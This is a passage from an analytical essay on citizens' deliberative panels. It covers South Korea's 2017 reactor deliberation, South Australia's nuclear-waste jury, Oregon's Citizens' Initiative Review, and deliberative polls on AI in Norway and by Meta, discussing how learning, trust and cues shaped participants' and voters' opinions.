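| Start of the final meeting, 13 October | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
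| End of the final meeting, 15 October | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |

The final question on construction offered no undecided option, and 59.5% chose to resume construction and 40.5% to halt it. Asked separately about the country's use of nuclear power, 53.2% wanted to reduce it and 35.5% to maintain it. Moon accepted both results. Work on the two reactors restarted, and the government said it would allow no new ones.

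The organisers also asked eight questions about nuclear power and energy, and the panel's scores improved with each survey. By the end, 68.5% of the panel got at least six right. 주 and colleagues ask why the organisers considered this sufficient instead of aiming for 80% or 90%. Nobody had decided in advance what score would show that a panel was ready to vote.

Among people who had an opinion, the share who favoured resuming construction barely changed, from 57% at the start to 59% at the end. The lead for resuming construction doubled from 9 points to about 18, mostly because more people had an opinion by the end.

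The process mostly helped undecided people reach a view, and they split in roughly the same way as everyone else. Between the telephone survey and the final vote, 23 people switched from halting construction to resuming it, and 10 switched the other way. Of the 161 who began undecided, 81 came to support the reactors and 73 to oppose them.

Few participants who had already taken a side changed it during the three-day final meeting. According to *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), three people switched from halting construction to resuming it, and eight switched the other way. The lead for resuming construction grew because 64 of the 109 participants who arrived undecided chose to resume it, while 36 chose to halt it.

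### What learning did

Researchers who used the panel's survey data disagree about whether learning caused these changes. 주 and colleagues report that a correlation between gaining knowledge and changing opinion could not be confirmed, so they see too little evidence to attribute the changes to deliberation.

A Seoul National University master's thesis, *공론조사의 의견 변경 메커니즘* (2019), separated people who formed an opinion from people who reversed one. How much people had learned helped explain why the undecided took a side, but not why others switched sides. Switching depended more on the setting in which people discussed the issue.

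*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) is less encouraging. It found that learning deepened political divisions over the reactors, and that the effect of learning depended on which way a person's opinion moved.

These findings could all be true. Suppose learning helps undecided progressives to conclude that the reactors are dangerous and undecided conservatives to conclude that the country needs them. More people would then have opinions and the political gap would widen, but almost nobody would switch sides. Science literacy also went with a wider political gap over climate change in Kahan's survey. Because learning would push some people towards the reactors and others away, the two effects could cancel out in a simple correlation. No one has shown that this happened, but it would explain all the results.

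Deeper division does not necessarily mean worse judgement. If people start with vague opinions and then work out which option fits their values, those with different values should end up further apart. In *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019) found that panellists who said they cared more about a stable energy supply and the cost of generating it were more likely to support the reactors, while those who said they cared more about safety and the environment were more likely to oppose them. The votes were consistent with the stated priorities, although some panellists may have chosen their vote first and their priorities afterwards.

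The 2021 fairness study also found that each extra point panellists gave the process on a seven-point fairness scale was associated with 42% higher odds of changing position during the final meeting. The study concludes that a fair process makes people more open to other views. But panellists rated the process only after they had decided, so those it had helped to make up their minds may have rated it as fairer out of gratitude.

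### Whose knowledge counted

The Korean process treated lay people as capable of deciding a question that governments had always settled with experts, provided they first learned what the experts taught. The organisers wrote that they did not fully trust citizens to understand the facts quickly without expert help, so they added lectures and measured participants' knowledge. One participant later said the surveys felt like an exam.

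The effect was only partly to make people defer. A discussion leader told 주 and colleagues that many panellists had worried about their lack of expertise, but realised they could judge for themselves once they saw gaps in what the experts knew.

Local knowledge had a lower status than technical expertise. The reactors' supporters sent ten speakers, almost all of them nuclear specialists. The opponents sent 12, half of them academics and the rest including campaigners, a financial analyst and a local resident. The verification committee called the organisers' failure to correct this imbalance a serious error. It was right that one side had more technical expertise, but it counted the resident as a non-expert. The case of Wynne's sheep farmers suggests that someone who has lived beside a plant for years might know things the specialists do not. At least one panellist agreed with the committee,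 and thought it inappropriate for a resident who had sued a plant's operator over a family's illnesses to sit among the experts.

Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, attribute the panel's concern for residents to a bias towards what panellists had heard most recently. Panellists could write down what the government should do after the decision, and many mentioned compensation or safety measures for people living nearby. The briefing and earlier debates had barely covered this, but the campaigners' last presentation had described residents near another plant who wanted to move away.

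The paper's data suggest a simpler explanation. Of the 90 answers about compensating residents, 71 concerned what to do if the government cancelled the reactors. The area would then have lost jobs and promised payments. Panellists may have wanted to compensate people for those losses rather than for any harm from radiation, and they could have reached that view without hearing a speech.

### Was it the wrong question?

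The Dissolve's essay also argues that the government asked the wrong question. Citizens' panels usually consider new technologies with few established interests, but this one had to decide whether to finish a half-built project that supported companies, careers and towns. The author thinks this encouraged the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent.

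That criticism is only partly right. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and its electricity will be worth 80, so it isn't worth starting. If the builders have already spent 30, finishing costs 70 and brings in 80, so it makes sense to continue. It was therefore reasonable for a panellist to compare the remaining costs and benefits, but bad reasoning to say "we can't waste the money". We can't tell from the votes how many people reasoned in each way.

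The essay also blames extremeness aversion, a tendency to avoid the options at either end of a range. Because the survey asked about both the two reactors and long-term policy, panellists could please both sides by supporting the reactors and a phase-out. The essay calls this combination contradictory. Isozaki (2018), in *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」*, instead infers that panellists wanted less nuclear power but did not think other sources could replace it immediately. The combination was coherent, because a country can finish two reactors, build no more and let its nuclear share fall as old plants close. Including the question about long-term policy may still have made it easier to vote for the reactors. The organisers could have tested this by asking half the panel only about the reactors.

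A better question might have been how to manage the energy transition. A conflict mediator told 주 and colleagues that these panels should decide how to do something, because a yes-or-no choice leaves little room for a third option. But the president had to decide whether to restart construction, and the narrow question gave an answer the government could act on within days.

### South Australia's jury on nuclear waste

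A year earlier, a smaller panel in South Australia had rejected a nuclear project. A royal commission had recommended that the state pursue a plan to store other countries' nuclear waste for a fee, estimating that income would exceed costs by more than A$100 billion over the project's life. The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, asked a citizens' jury under what circumstances, if any, the state should pursue the idea. The jury had about 350 members, many times the usual number, and met for six days in October and November 2016.

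Two-thirds of the jurors said that the state should not do so under any circumstances. In their report, the jurors stressed that Aboriginal people had not consented. They also challenged the economic forecasts, which relied on one set of consultants' assumptions about what foreign governments would pay for a service that had no existing market. Many jurors did not trust the state government to manage the project.

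The jurors needed very little nuclear physics to raise these objections. They examined what the experts' conclusions were based on, as the Cambridge board did when it noticed how much of the case for safety rested on analogy. To do this, they had to understand how a forecast depends on its assumptions, which is a kind of technical knowledge, though not about reactors or waste.

Weatherill had not promised to obey the jury. He proposed a referendum instead, but the opposition party refused to support the project, and he abandoned it in 2017.

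### Trust or understanding

Trust in institutions does not neatly explain why the Koreans said yes and the South Australians said no. On a seven-point scale, the Korean panellists rated their trust in the government, the nuclear operators, campaign groups, the media and the internet below 5. Only nuclear experts scored above 5. 주 and colleagues think this trust in experts contributed a lot to the final vote. That is plausible, but they do not show that panellists who trusted the experts more were more likely to support the reactors. Supporters may also have trusted the experts because they agreed with them.

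Neither panel simply followed its sponsor. Moon had campaigned against the reactors, but the panel voted to finish them, and the jury voted against storing waste even though Weatherill was interested in it. This is good evidence that neither government controlled the result, and it makes trust in the sponsor a poor explanation for how the panels voted.

The two projects also required different amounts of trust. South Korea had run nuclear plants for decades, so panellists could judge two more reactors partly by that record. To accept their project, the South Australians had to believe that there would be customers, that prices would hold and that governments would look after dangerous waste for longer than any government has lasted. A person with the same knowledge and the same moderate trust in institutions in both cases could reasonably have accepted the reactors and rejected the waste.

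Matsui (2020) analysed deliberative polls on nuclear power in South Korea and Japan. In Japan in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly as people learned and deliberated. In South Korea, support for finishing the reactors rose. Opinion moved in opposite directions after similar lessons, which also suggests that technical knowledge alone does not decide these questions.

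Panellists still needed to know something about electricity supply to weigh the case for waiting until alternatives were ready. Understanding lets people identify which claims matter, but they must then decide whether to believe them. The Korean panel got little help with that, since nobody resolved the experts' factual disputes, and the South Australian jury wanted a more reliable forecast than the one it had.

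The clearest effect of trust is on whether people take part and accept the result. In 2017 both sides complained about the rules and threatened at times to walk out. Regular meetings with the organisers, which the campaigners had demanded, kept both sides involved, and the campaigners accepted the decision when they lost. In Asia Economy's *Review Committee*, an organiser of a later public consultation, about storing spent fuel at the Wolseong nuclear plant, says that civic groups from the nearby city of Ulsan boycotted the whole process. The consultation's chair insisted that nothing had been distorted, but the people who most needed convincing had not taken part.

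## The Citizens' Initiative Review: advice for voters who did not take part

Together, the Korean and South Australian panels taught about 800 people, while millions of others had to live with the results without having heard the evidence. If good oversight takes informed judgement, a panel must either decide for everyone else or pass on what its members learned. The US state of Oregon tried the second approach with the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small group of voters studies a proposed law and writes a page of advice for other voters.

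### A page in the official guide

Citizens in Oregon can propose laws and put them to a statewide vote as ballot measures. The state legislature tried out the Review in 2010 and made it permanent the next year. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) evaluated its first five years, including trials outside the official Oregon process. For each review, the organisation Healthy Democracy drew a citizens' jury of 19 to 24 registered voters by stratified lottery.

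In 2014, panellists spent the first day learning about the process and the measure. Over the next two days they wrote questions and put them to campaigners from both sides, who sat together and could rebut one another. On the last day they chose "key findings" and wrote arguments for and against the measure. Oregon printed the findings and arguments unedited, along with the panel's vote, in the pamphlet it mails to every voter.

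To save money, the organisers cut the panels from five days to three and a half in 2014. They also dropped most of the neutral witnesses, who had helped earlier panels check the campaigners' claims, and gave panellists a list of claims that the campaigners had written. Editing this list was quicker than drafting from scratch, but Gastil and colleagues warned that the list gave the campaigners more power over the final page.

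### Labels on genetically modified food

In August 2014 a panel of 20 studied Measure 92, which would have required labels on packaged food with GM ingredients. It voted 11–9 against. The page it wrote is in a collection of statements by the Citizens' Initiative Review (2021), and its findings included these:

- Labels would give shoppers more information and more control over what they buy.
- The labels would not show which ingredients were genetically modified, or how much of the product they made up.
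- Meat and dairy products from animals raised on GM feed would not need a label.
- Shoppers could already choose food labelled organic or non-GMO.
- Sixty-four countries required labels, and food prices had not gone up when they introduced them.
- Printing labels would cost little compared with the work of complying, such as keeping GM and other crops apart.

Most of this is knowledge of effects and policy. People don't need to understand gene splicing to see that a label is more useful if it names the modified ingredient. The science came up mainly in the case for the measure. The nine supporters cited mounting evidence that GM crops had increased herbicide use, and two organisations' view that questions remained about long-term effects on health. On health they were relying on those organisations' authority, which a reader could not judge from the page.

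The page is only moderate evidence of the panellists' own reasoning, because campaigners drafted many of the claims. The organisers also randomly assigned panellists to write the case for or against, whatever their own view.

This review went worse than the others that year. Moderators changed the agenda as they went along, and at times neither they nor the panellists knew whether a vote would pick findings for editing or put them directly into the statement. Half the panel said they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision, the lowest share in the five reviews of 2014. Gastil and colleagues checked the first nine statements and found that, on average, 98% of sentences were free of factual or legal error, but the figure for this review's statement was only 91.3%. One finding wrongly implied that the measure would require labels on non-GM food. Another was that shops should label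 any GM salmon they sell, which is an opinion in favour of the measure and doesn't belong in a list of facts.

The measure lost the public vote by 837 votes. Perkins Coie's *Oregon GMO Labeling Initiative Fails After Recount* gives the final count as 752,737 for and 753,574 against. The measure's supporters said their opponents had outspent them by more than $12 million (Cooper, 2014, *Oregon GMO labeling proponents concede defeat*).

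Gastil and colleagues suggest that the panel may have decided the outcome. They estimate that 36% of Oregon voters, or about 540,000 people, read a statement that year. If the page persuaded 419 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, to vote no instead of yes, it changed the result. In a survey experiment, reading the page made no detectable difference to how people meant to vote on the measure, but an experiment with a few hundred people could not detect an effect that small.

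Two weeks after the Oregon panel, 20 voters in Colorado considered a very similar law and heard some of the same campaigners. They voted 11–9 in favour, though Colorado's electorate then rejected the law, with 66% against. The two panels' opposite results are weak evidence that lay judgement is unstable, because only two people would have had to vote differently to turn one result into the other. Among 20 people drawn from an evenly divided public, the lottery alone will often produce a difference of that size. An 11–9 vote is therefore almost no evidence of what the whole electorate would conclude if it studied the issue.

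The two panels' findings were much more alike than their votes. The Colorado panellists also wrote that the labels would not identify the GM ingredients, that meat and dairy would be exempt, that other labels already existed and that 64 countries required labelling. The overlap may be partly because campaigners supplied similar claims in both states. Still, it suggests that a small panel is more reliable for establishing facts than for predicting what an informed public would think.

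### Fifteen reviews compared

*How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* (Knobloch and Gastil, 2021) compares 15 reviews from 2010 to 2018. Seven were official Oregon reviews, the last in 2016, and eight were trials in Arizona, California, Colorado, Massachusetts and parts of Oregon. The 318 panellists were confident that they had learned enough to make an informed decision, giving an average rating of 4.65 out of 5.

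The length of a review seemed to matter. The average was 4.83 in five-day reviews and 4.57 in shorter ones. Panellists also reported larger changes of opinion in the longer reviews, 1.42 points against 1.12 on a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. Opinions also changed more in official reviews than in trials (1.35 points against 1.09), perhaps because panellists took the job more seriously when every voter would receive their page.

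The only five-day reviews were the first four, which were all official, held in Oregon and from the years when neutral witnesses appeared. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of an extra day from these other differences. It also relies on panellists' own impressions of how much they learned and, in most years, on their memory of what they used to think. In 2014, when researchers asked for opinions beforehand, they recorded larger changes.

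Panellists who thought their review had weighed the arguments well were more satisfied and more confident that they had learned enough, but they were no more likely to have changed their minds. Someone can study an issue carefully and find that their first opinion was right, so this result is not a failure.

### What readers learned

*Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025, *Sociological Science*) provides the most comprehensive evidence on people outside the panels. It pooled survey experiments on 13 reviews in five states between 2010 and 2018. The 10,872 respondents were all registered voters who intended to vote but had not yet done so, and who had not seen the official guide or the panel's statement.

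The researchers randomly assigned some respondents to read the statement, while the others read the official guide or nothing. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the measure were true or false, and said how sure they were. A confident correct answer scored +2, an unsure correct answer +1, "don't know" 0, an unsure wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. This produced 67,120 scores on 82 claims, but because of missing data, most analyses used between 25,000 and 55,000.

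Reading the statement made people more accurate in every group studied, but the gains were modest. Among white respondents, the share of answers that were both correct and confident was about 10 percentage points higher for readers than for non-readers, compared with about 7 points among Hispanic respondents. Asian and Black respondents also gained less than white respondents.

Ársælsson and Gastil call these differences small. In their standardised model, the effect of reading was 0.15 for white respondents, and the shortfall terms were −0.014 for Asian and Black respondents and −0.025 for Hispanic respondents. But the size of these terms depends partly on how common each group is in the sample, which was mostly white. The percentages better show the gap for Hispanic readers, who learned roughly 30% less than white readers.

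People in households earning $40,000 to $80,000 gained slightly more than people in poorer or richer households, though part of this result was no longer statistically clear once the researchers controlled for faith in deliberation. Gains did not differ detectably by sex, age, interest in politics or education. The education result counts against the literacy argument because it implies that people with little schooling can learn from a page like this about as well as graduates can. Both groups started with almost the same knowledge, since hardly anyone knows the details of a ballot measure in advance.

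The researchers tested two explanations for the ethnic gap, and neither accounted for it. Asian, Black and Hispanic respondents had a little less faith in deliberation, but allowing for this did not shrink the gap. They also had not started out knowing less. Ársælsson and Gastil suggest, but did not test, that members of minorities may doubt that a panel of about 20 people, most of them white, considered their concerns. Women, who make up about half of each panel, gained as much as men, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

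In an earlier analysis of the 2014 reviews, Gastil and colleagues found that people who read the statement answered 56% of questions about Measure 92 correctly, compared with 39% in the control group. Across that year's five measures, reading the statement raised scores by about 13 percentage points, more than the gap of about 9 points between people with the least and the most education.

Supporters and opponents of Measure 92 both became more accurate, even about facts that were awkward for their side. The nanotechnology experiment might have suggested a worse result, because the same balanced text pushed people with different values apart in that study. The statement was less effective at correcting false beliefs. Readers mostly moved from believing a false claim to being unsure about it.

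There are two reasons to discount these results. The questions covered claims that appeared in the statements, so the experiments partly measured whether people had read the statements. In Colorado, reading the state's ordinary voter guide raised knowledge about as much as reading the panel's statement did. This suggests that a neutral civil servant might teach voters as well as a citizens' panel, at least where voters trust the civil servant.

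Voters at home also don't have a researcher asking them to read the statement. In 2014, 54% of likely voters in Oregon had heard of the Review, and estimates of the share who read a statement range from 36% to 44%, depending on how the researchers counted. That is a lot of people for a process with 20 participants, but most voters still decided without reading one. The statements needed about a twelfth-grade reading level, which may have put some voters off. Oregon's standard for government information is no higher than tenth grade.

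### Facts to learn or a side to follow

A panel's page could teach a voter enough facts to reach a decision, or the voter could skip the facts and copy the panel's vote. Copying asks far less of people and would matter more for a subject as technical as AI, so it's worth knowing whether anyone does it.

In 2014 Gastil and colleagues removed the panel's vote from half the statements they showed to Oregon respondents. Removing it did not change how people intended to vote. Support for a proposal to open up primary elections was 56% in the control group and 44% among people who read the statement, whether or not it included the panel's 14–5 vote against the proposal. Many people did not take in the vote even when they saw it. Among those who had just read that the Measure 92 panel opposed the measure by 11 to 9, only 26% recalled that a small majority was against, and 27% thought the panel was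 in favour.

Readers sometimes even moved away from the panel. In 2010 a panel backed medical marijuana dispensaries by 13 to 11, but people who read its statement became more likely to oppose them, apparently because the first finding was that the measure was unclear about regulation and enforcement. Election results tell a similar story:

| Place and year | Measure | Panel's vote | Public vote |
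|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, 2010 | Longer mandatory sentences | 21–3 against | 57% for |
| Oregon, 2010 | Marijuana dispensaries | 13–11 for | 56% against |
| Oregon, 2012 | Private casinos | 17–7 against | 71% against |
| Oregon, 2012 | Corporate tax refunds to go to schools | 19–5 for | 60% for |
| Jackson County, 2014 | Ban on growing GM crops | 14–6 for | 66% for |
| Oregon, 2014 | Open primary elections | 14–5 against | 68% against |
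| Oregon, 2014 | GM food labels | 11–9 against | 50.03% against |
| Colorado, 2014 | GM food labels | 11–9 for | 66% against |
| Phoenix, 2014 | City pension reform | 11–8 against | 57% against |

The public sided with the panel in six cases out of nine. It might have done so without any panels, and on mandatory sentences it ignored a nearly unanimous one. (The Jackson County and Phoenix statements did not include the vote.)

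So the Review seems to work mainly by teaching. But trust also matters, because a reader who thinks the panel is biased has no reason to believe its facts. Ársælsson and Gastil cite earlier research in which the statements' effect depended partly on trust in citizen deliberation. Removing the vote does not test the role of trust, since readers still knew that a citizens' panel had written the page. A better experiment would show everyone the same page but tell different groups that it came from a citizens' panel, a government office or a campaign.

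### Lupia's insurance voters

Voters do follow cues in other settings. In 1988 Californians faced five rival measures on car insurance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll*, the insurance industry sponsored Propositions 104 and 106, trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100, a state politician and an insurance executive sponsored Proposition 101, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader was behind Proposition 103. The various sides spent more than $80 million, according to lecture slides by Lupia (2004). Few people could have worked through the details of all five measures.

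Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters to see whether they needed to understand insurance ballot measures in detail. Some knew a good deal about what the measures would do. Others knew little about that but knew which measures the insurance industry supported. Lupia found that this second group could use the industry's position as a shortcut and vote much as well-informed people did. For example, if you want cheaper insurance and know that insurers oppose Proposition 103, you have a decent reason to vote for it without reading it.

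On Proposition 103, badly informed voters who knew the industry's position were within 1 percentage point of well-informed voters who also knew it. Badly informed voters who didn't know it were 49 points away. The scoring exaggerated this contrast, because people earned credit on the knowledge questions for leaving wrong answers blank, even if they had skipped the question. Without that credit, the pattern is weaker but still present, with gaps of about 3 and 36 percentage points.

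Lupia judged votes by whether they matched those of well-informed people. The study therefore shows that a cue can replace detailed knowledge only if we assume that the well-informed voters chose what was best for themselves. It also compared people who happened to know the industry's position with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Lupia's study is still the clearest support for the bolder form of the substitution argument. Learning one fact about who wanted what made up for much of the voters' lack of expertise in insurance law.

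### Panels as trust proxies

Knowing what an industry wants is useful when its interests are obvious, but on many issues they are unclear or several industries disagree. The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren proposed in 2012 that mini-publics could help in such cases. *Can deliberative minipublics address the cognitive challenges of democratic citizenship?* (Warren and Gastil, 2015) develops the idea. It starts from the observation that even the most attentive citizens cannot know much about most of the decisions that affect them, and so must trust others with some of the thinking. Democracies have always relied on this trust, but they give people little help in choosing whom to trust.

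A trust proxy is a body whose judgement people adopt because they have reason to trust it, without working through the issue themselves. Parties, newspapers and campaign groups already play this role, but they usually want something from the people they advise. Members of a mini-public do not run for office or sell anything. They resemble the voters they advise, but have spent days studying the evidence, which most voters have not. A voter who has reason to believe this can sensibly follow their advice.

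Voters may not believe the statement, however. When Gastil and colleagues asked Oregonians why someone might choose not to read a statement, 57% agreed that one reason was seeing the world very differently from the people who write it. Among people who read the Measure 92 statement for the first time, only 22% thought the key findings were neutral. Of the rest, more thought the findings were slanted against the measure than for it. Some distrust of a statement that contained errors and a stray opinion is healthy, but it limits what a proxy can do.

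Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. John Gastil helped develop the theory of trust proxies and co-wrote all three studies of the Review described here. The studies include many unflattering results, so there is no sign of selective reporting, but replication by researchers with no stake in the idea would be useful.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks it would be wrong for citizens to follow a panel's recommendation simply because the panel made it, even if the panel were always competent and honest. In her view, self-government requires citizens to justify to one another the laws they all have to obey, with reasons that others can accept. People who defer to a panel they did not choose and cannot vote out give up their part in writing those laws.

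Lafont rejects the argument, often made by defenders of mini-publics, that a random sample is made up of people like us and so reaches the conclusions we would reach. She replies that the members resemble the public only at the beginning. After several days of evidence and argument they have changed their minds, as they are meant to, and the majority now holds views that the rest of the public does not share. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a reply to critics of her book on the subject, she compares the idea that panellists represent everyone with the populist idea that a leader embodies the people.

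One reply is that her standard would rule out most of politics. People rely on parties, unions, doctors and friends all the time, but rarely blindly, because they can watch how their advisers behave and stop listening to them. That is true, but a panel that meets once and disbands has no track record for voters to check. They can only judge the process that produces such panels, and would need to know a good deal about it.

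Other defenders accept a limited form of deference that takes account of differences between citizens, which is possible when a statement gives arguments from both sides. A shopper who mainly cares about herbicides can see that they were a reason for the minority's vote in Oregon, and give the majority's vote less weight. As the vote gets closer, readers should rely more on the reasons and less on the total.

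The Review also leaves the decision with the voters, as Ársælsson and Gastil stress. Lafont herself prefers "participatory" uses of mini-publics, which contribute to public debate, to "empowered" uses, which give the panel the power to decide. The Oregon page seems much closer to a participatory use. Her objection applies far more strongly to South Korea, where a president promised to follow the panel's vote.

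Lafont's objection still partly applies to Oregon. She distinguishes political, reflective and informational blind deference, and readers of the Measure 92 page showed the informational kind, because they had to take its facts on trust. Anyone who believed that the measure required labels on non-GM food was misled by trusting the panel. But voters also have to trust newspapers and official guides for their facts, so this is a reason to check panels' statements before printing them, and hardly a reason to do without panels.

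### When cues mislead

*The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) used a mathematical model, the insurance survey and laboratory experiments to work out when shortcuts fail. In the model, a vote produces the result a fully informed majority would want only if voters have enough credible cues from others. Without certain kinds of information, even rational voters can bring about the outcome they like least, and groups with money can exploit this.

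The insurers put campaign money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, which turned a useful cue into a misleading one. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* reported that the insurers' $60 million campaign had convinced many voters outside the Los Angeles area that Nader's measure might raise their rates. The measure passed narrowly.

Voters can also misread a cue when they know its source. A cue from a self-interested group works because voters know what the group wants, but sometimes they know less than they think. A company that expects strict regulation may support a weak law to prevent a strong one. A voter could wrongly conclude that the law must be tough on the industry, or that it must be harmless because the industry likes it. This could easily happen with AI, where some of the companies that would have to obey a law also help to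 write it.

A panel has no such interest, but the way its page presents arguments can still mislead voters. In Jackson County, Gastil and colleagues gave voters the same arguments about the GM crop ban in different orders. When the case for the ban came first, 63% rated the arguments against it as weak. When the case against came first, 61% rated those same arguments as strong. The order did not measurably change how people voted, but voters weighing the arguments on their merits should not have been so sensitive to it.

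Panels can also correct bad cues by finding out who is behind a proposal. In its statement, which is in the Citizens' Initiative Review's collection, the Phoenix panel warned voters that the group that wrote and funded the pension measure did not disclose where its own money came from. Voters wanted the same information about the panels. When Gastil and colleagues asked Oregonians what they would most need to know before trusting a statement, the top answer was who had paid for the review. Only about half of the people who read the Measure 92 page thought it told them enough about who had sponsored and organised the review.

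## Deliberative polls on AI in Norway and for Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and makes chatbots and smart glasses, has commissioned a series of large deliberative polls on AI, so who paid for a panel matters here too. A smaller poll in Norway had public funding. The Meta and Norwegian polls both compared participants with a control group, so they give better evidence of how such events affect people's opinions than the Korean process or the American forum on human enhancement, which had no control groups.

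### Three decisions for Norwegian officials

In June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, researchers asked Norwegians whether public bodies should be open to using AI in three kinds of decision. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, published the results. Officials still made all three decisions without AI, as Arnesen explains in *Enhancing public sector AI*, a policy brief:

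- Where to settle refugees. Case managers match each refugee to a municipality, and AI might help them do it faster or better.
- Which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work. A model could predict how long each person will be away, so that the welfare agency could direct its support.
- Whom to release on parole. Some other countries use models that predict reoffending, and these are controversial.

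The researchers drew 24,001 people at random from the national population register, and 207 (under 1%) took part. Of these, 118 discussed AI. The other 89 discussed carbon capture and storage and served as the control group.

Official registers also covered the people who declined, so the researchers could compare them with participants. According to the paper's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), participants were similar to non-participants in gender, income and place of birth. But participants were more likely to have higher education (61% against 36%) and to have voted in the last election (81% against 69%). Reweighting the answers by age, gender and county made almost no difference to the results. The weights did not cover education, where the gap was widest, so it is less certain that Norwegians without higher education would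 have responded the same way.

Participants received briefing material in advance and met online for five hours, with an automated moderator running the small groups. Each group voted on which two questions to send to the experts, and a researcher asked the experts the most popular ones. The process was much shorter than the four full days that Chwalisz recommends.

### What changed in Norway

Participants rated their support from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly). The table shows the averages.

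| Use of AI | AI group before | AI group after | Control group before | Control group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Support rose by about 0.9 points for each use, while support in the control group barely changed. Opinion on parole moved from opposition to slight support, and opinion on the other two uses moved from roughly neutral to slightly above "support somewhat".

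In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of the event is 0.85 points for sick-leave meetings, 0.94 for refugees and 1.00 for parole. The supplement reverses the last two figures, apparently because its column labels are swapped. The model's starting value for the control group is 3.53 under "refugee" and 4.24 under "parole", but the group's actual averages were 4.19 for refugees and 3.49 for parole. The mistake hardly matters because the two effects are so similar.

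Participants also rated their own knowledge of AI, on a scale from 1 (very good knowledge) to 5 (none). Their average improved slightly, from 3.61, nearer "little knowledge", to 3.22, nearer "somewhat good knowledge", while the control group stayed at about 3.85. These ratings are impressions, not test scores, and the strongest opponents of GM food also rated their own understanding highly.

Arnesen and colleagues present the poll as experimental evidence that knowledge and support go together. The experiment shows that the event raised both. The control group also deliberated, so a pleasant day or the attention of researchers can't easily explain the difference. But the researchers assigned people to a whole event, with a briefing, a discussion and expert answers, and any of these could have raised support for reasons other than knowledge.

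Knowledge alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise in support. Self-rated knowledge rose by about half a standard deviation. If knowledge were as weakly linked to approval as in the surveys that Allum and colleagues analysed, that would raise support by about 0.04 standard deviations, but support rose by around 0.6 or more. The comparison is rough because those surveys tested knowledge of general science, not AI. Trust in the experts may also have contributed. *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, a survey in Singapore, found no direct link between objective knowledge of AI and support for the drones, but people who found scientists and the authorities credible were more supportive.

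The wording of the questions also limits what the answers mean. Participants said whether officials should be "open to" AI or should open up its use, but they had no finished system to examine for errors. A Norwegian participant could reasonably have said yes and then rejected a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check after seeing whom it wrongly flagged.

The change brought citizens' views closer to those of the people who run public services. fAIrgov's conference page, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, describes a survey of 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. The administrators claimed the most knowledge of AI and were the keenest to use it for settling refugees, while the citizens were the most sceptical. Perhaps administrators are keener because they understand the work better, in which case the poll helped citizens to catch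 up. But they may also be keener because AI could save them time, while refugees would suffer the effects of a bad placement.

### Meta's forum of October 2023

Meta's forum was much larger and asked about chatbots. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report that 1,545 people took part over a weekend: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the event. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, ran the forum with Meta. Fishkin and his colleague Alice Siu also worked on the Norwegian poll, so the two studies are not fully independent.

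The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 members of its online panels, and about a third said they were interested. Most of these received an invitation, and the rest went into the control group. Of the people invited, 39% took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey, so the two groups may have differed in how much they cared about AI. In Germany, their views already differed detectably on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, though seldom by much.

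After weighting, the participants were representative in age, gender and education, and the report calls them highly representative. But about 60% had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which is high for a product less than a year old, and weighting by age doesn't correct for an interest in chatbots.

Participants met in video groups, where an automated moderator managed the speaking queue and nudged quiet members. Groups typically had 5 to 12 people and met up to four times, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study that reuses the data. Between discussions, participants asked experts questions. An advisory committee had checked the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. These covered matters such as which sources a chatbot should use, whether it could be offensive, how human it should seem and whether people could have romantic relationships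 with it.

The clearest results were about data. The table shows how many people, before and after the forum, favoured letting chatbots use past conversations to improve the service.

| Condition | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| If the user is informed | 78% → 78% | 77% → 74% | 73% → 84% | 67% → 75% |
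| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |

To find out how much of a change came from the forum, the researchers calculated:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control group after − control group before)

American participants' support for using conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The control group's support also fell, by about 0.37 points, so the forum accounts for only about 0.6 points of the drop.

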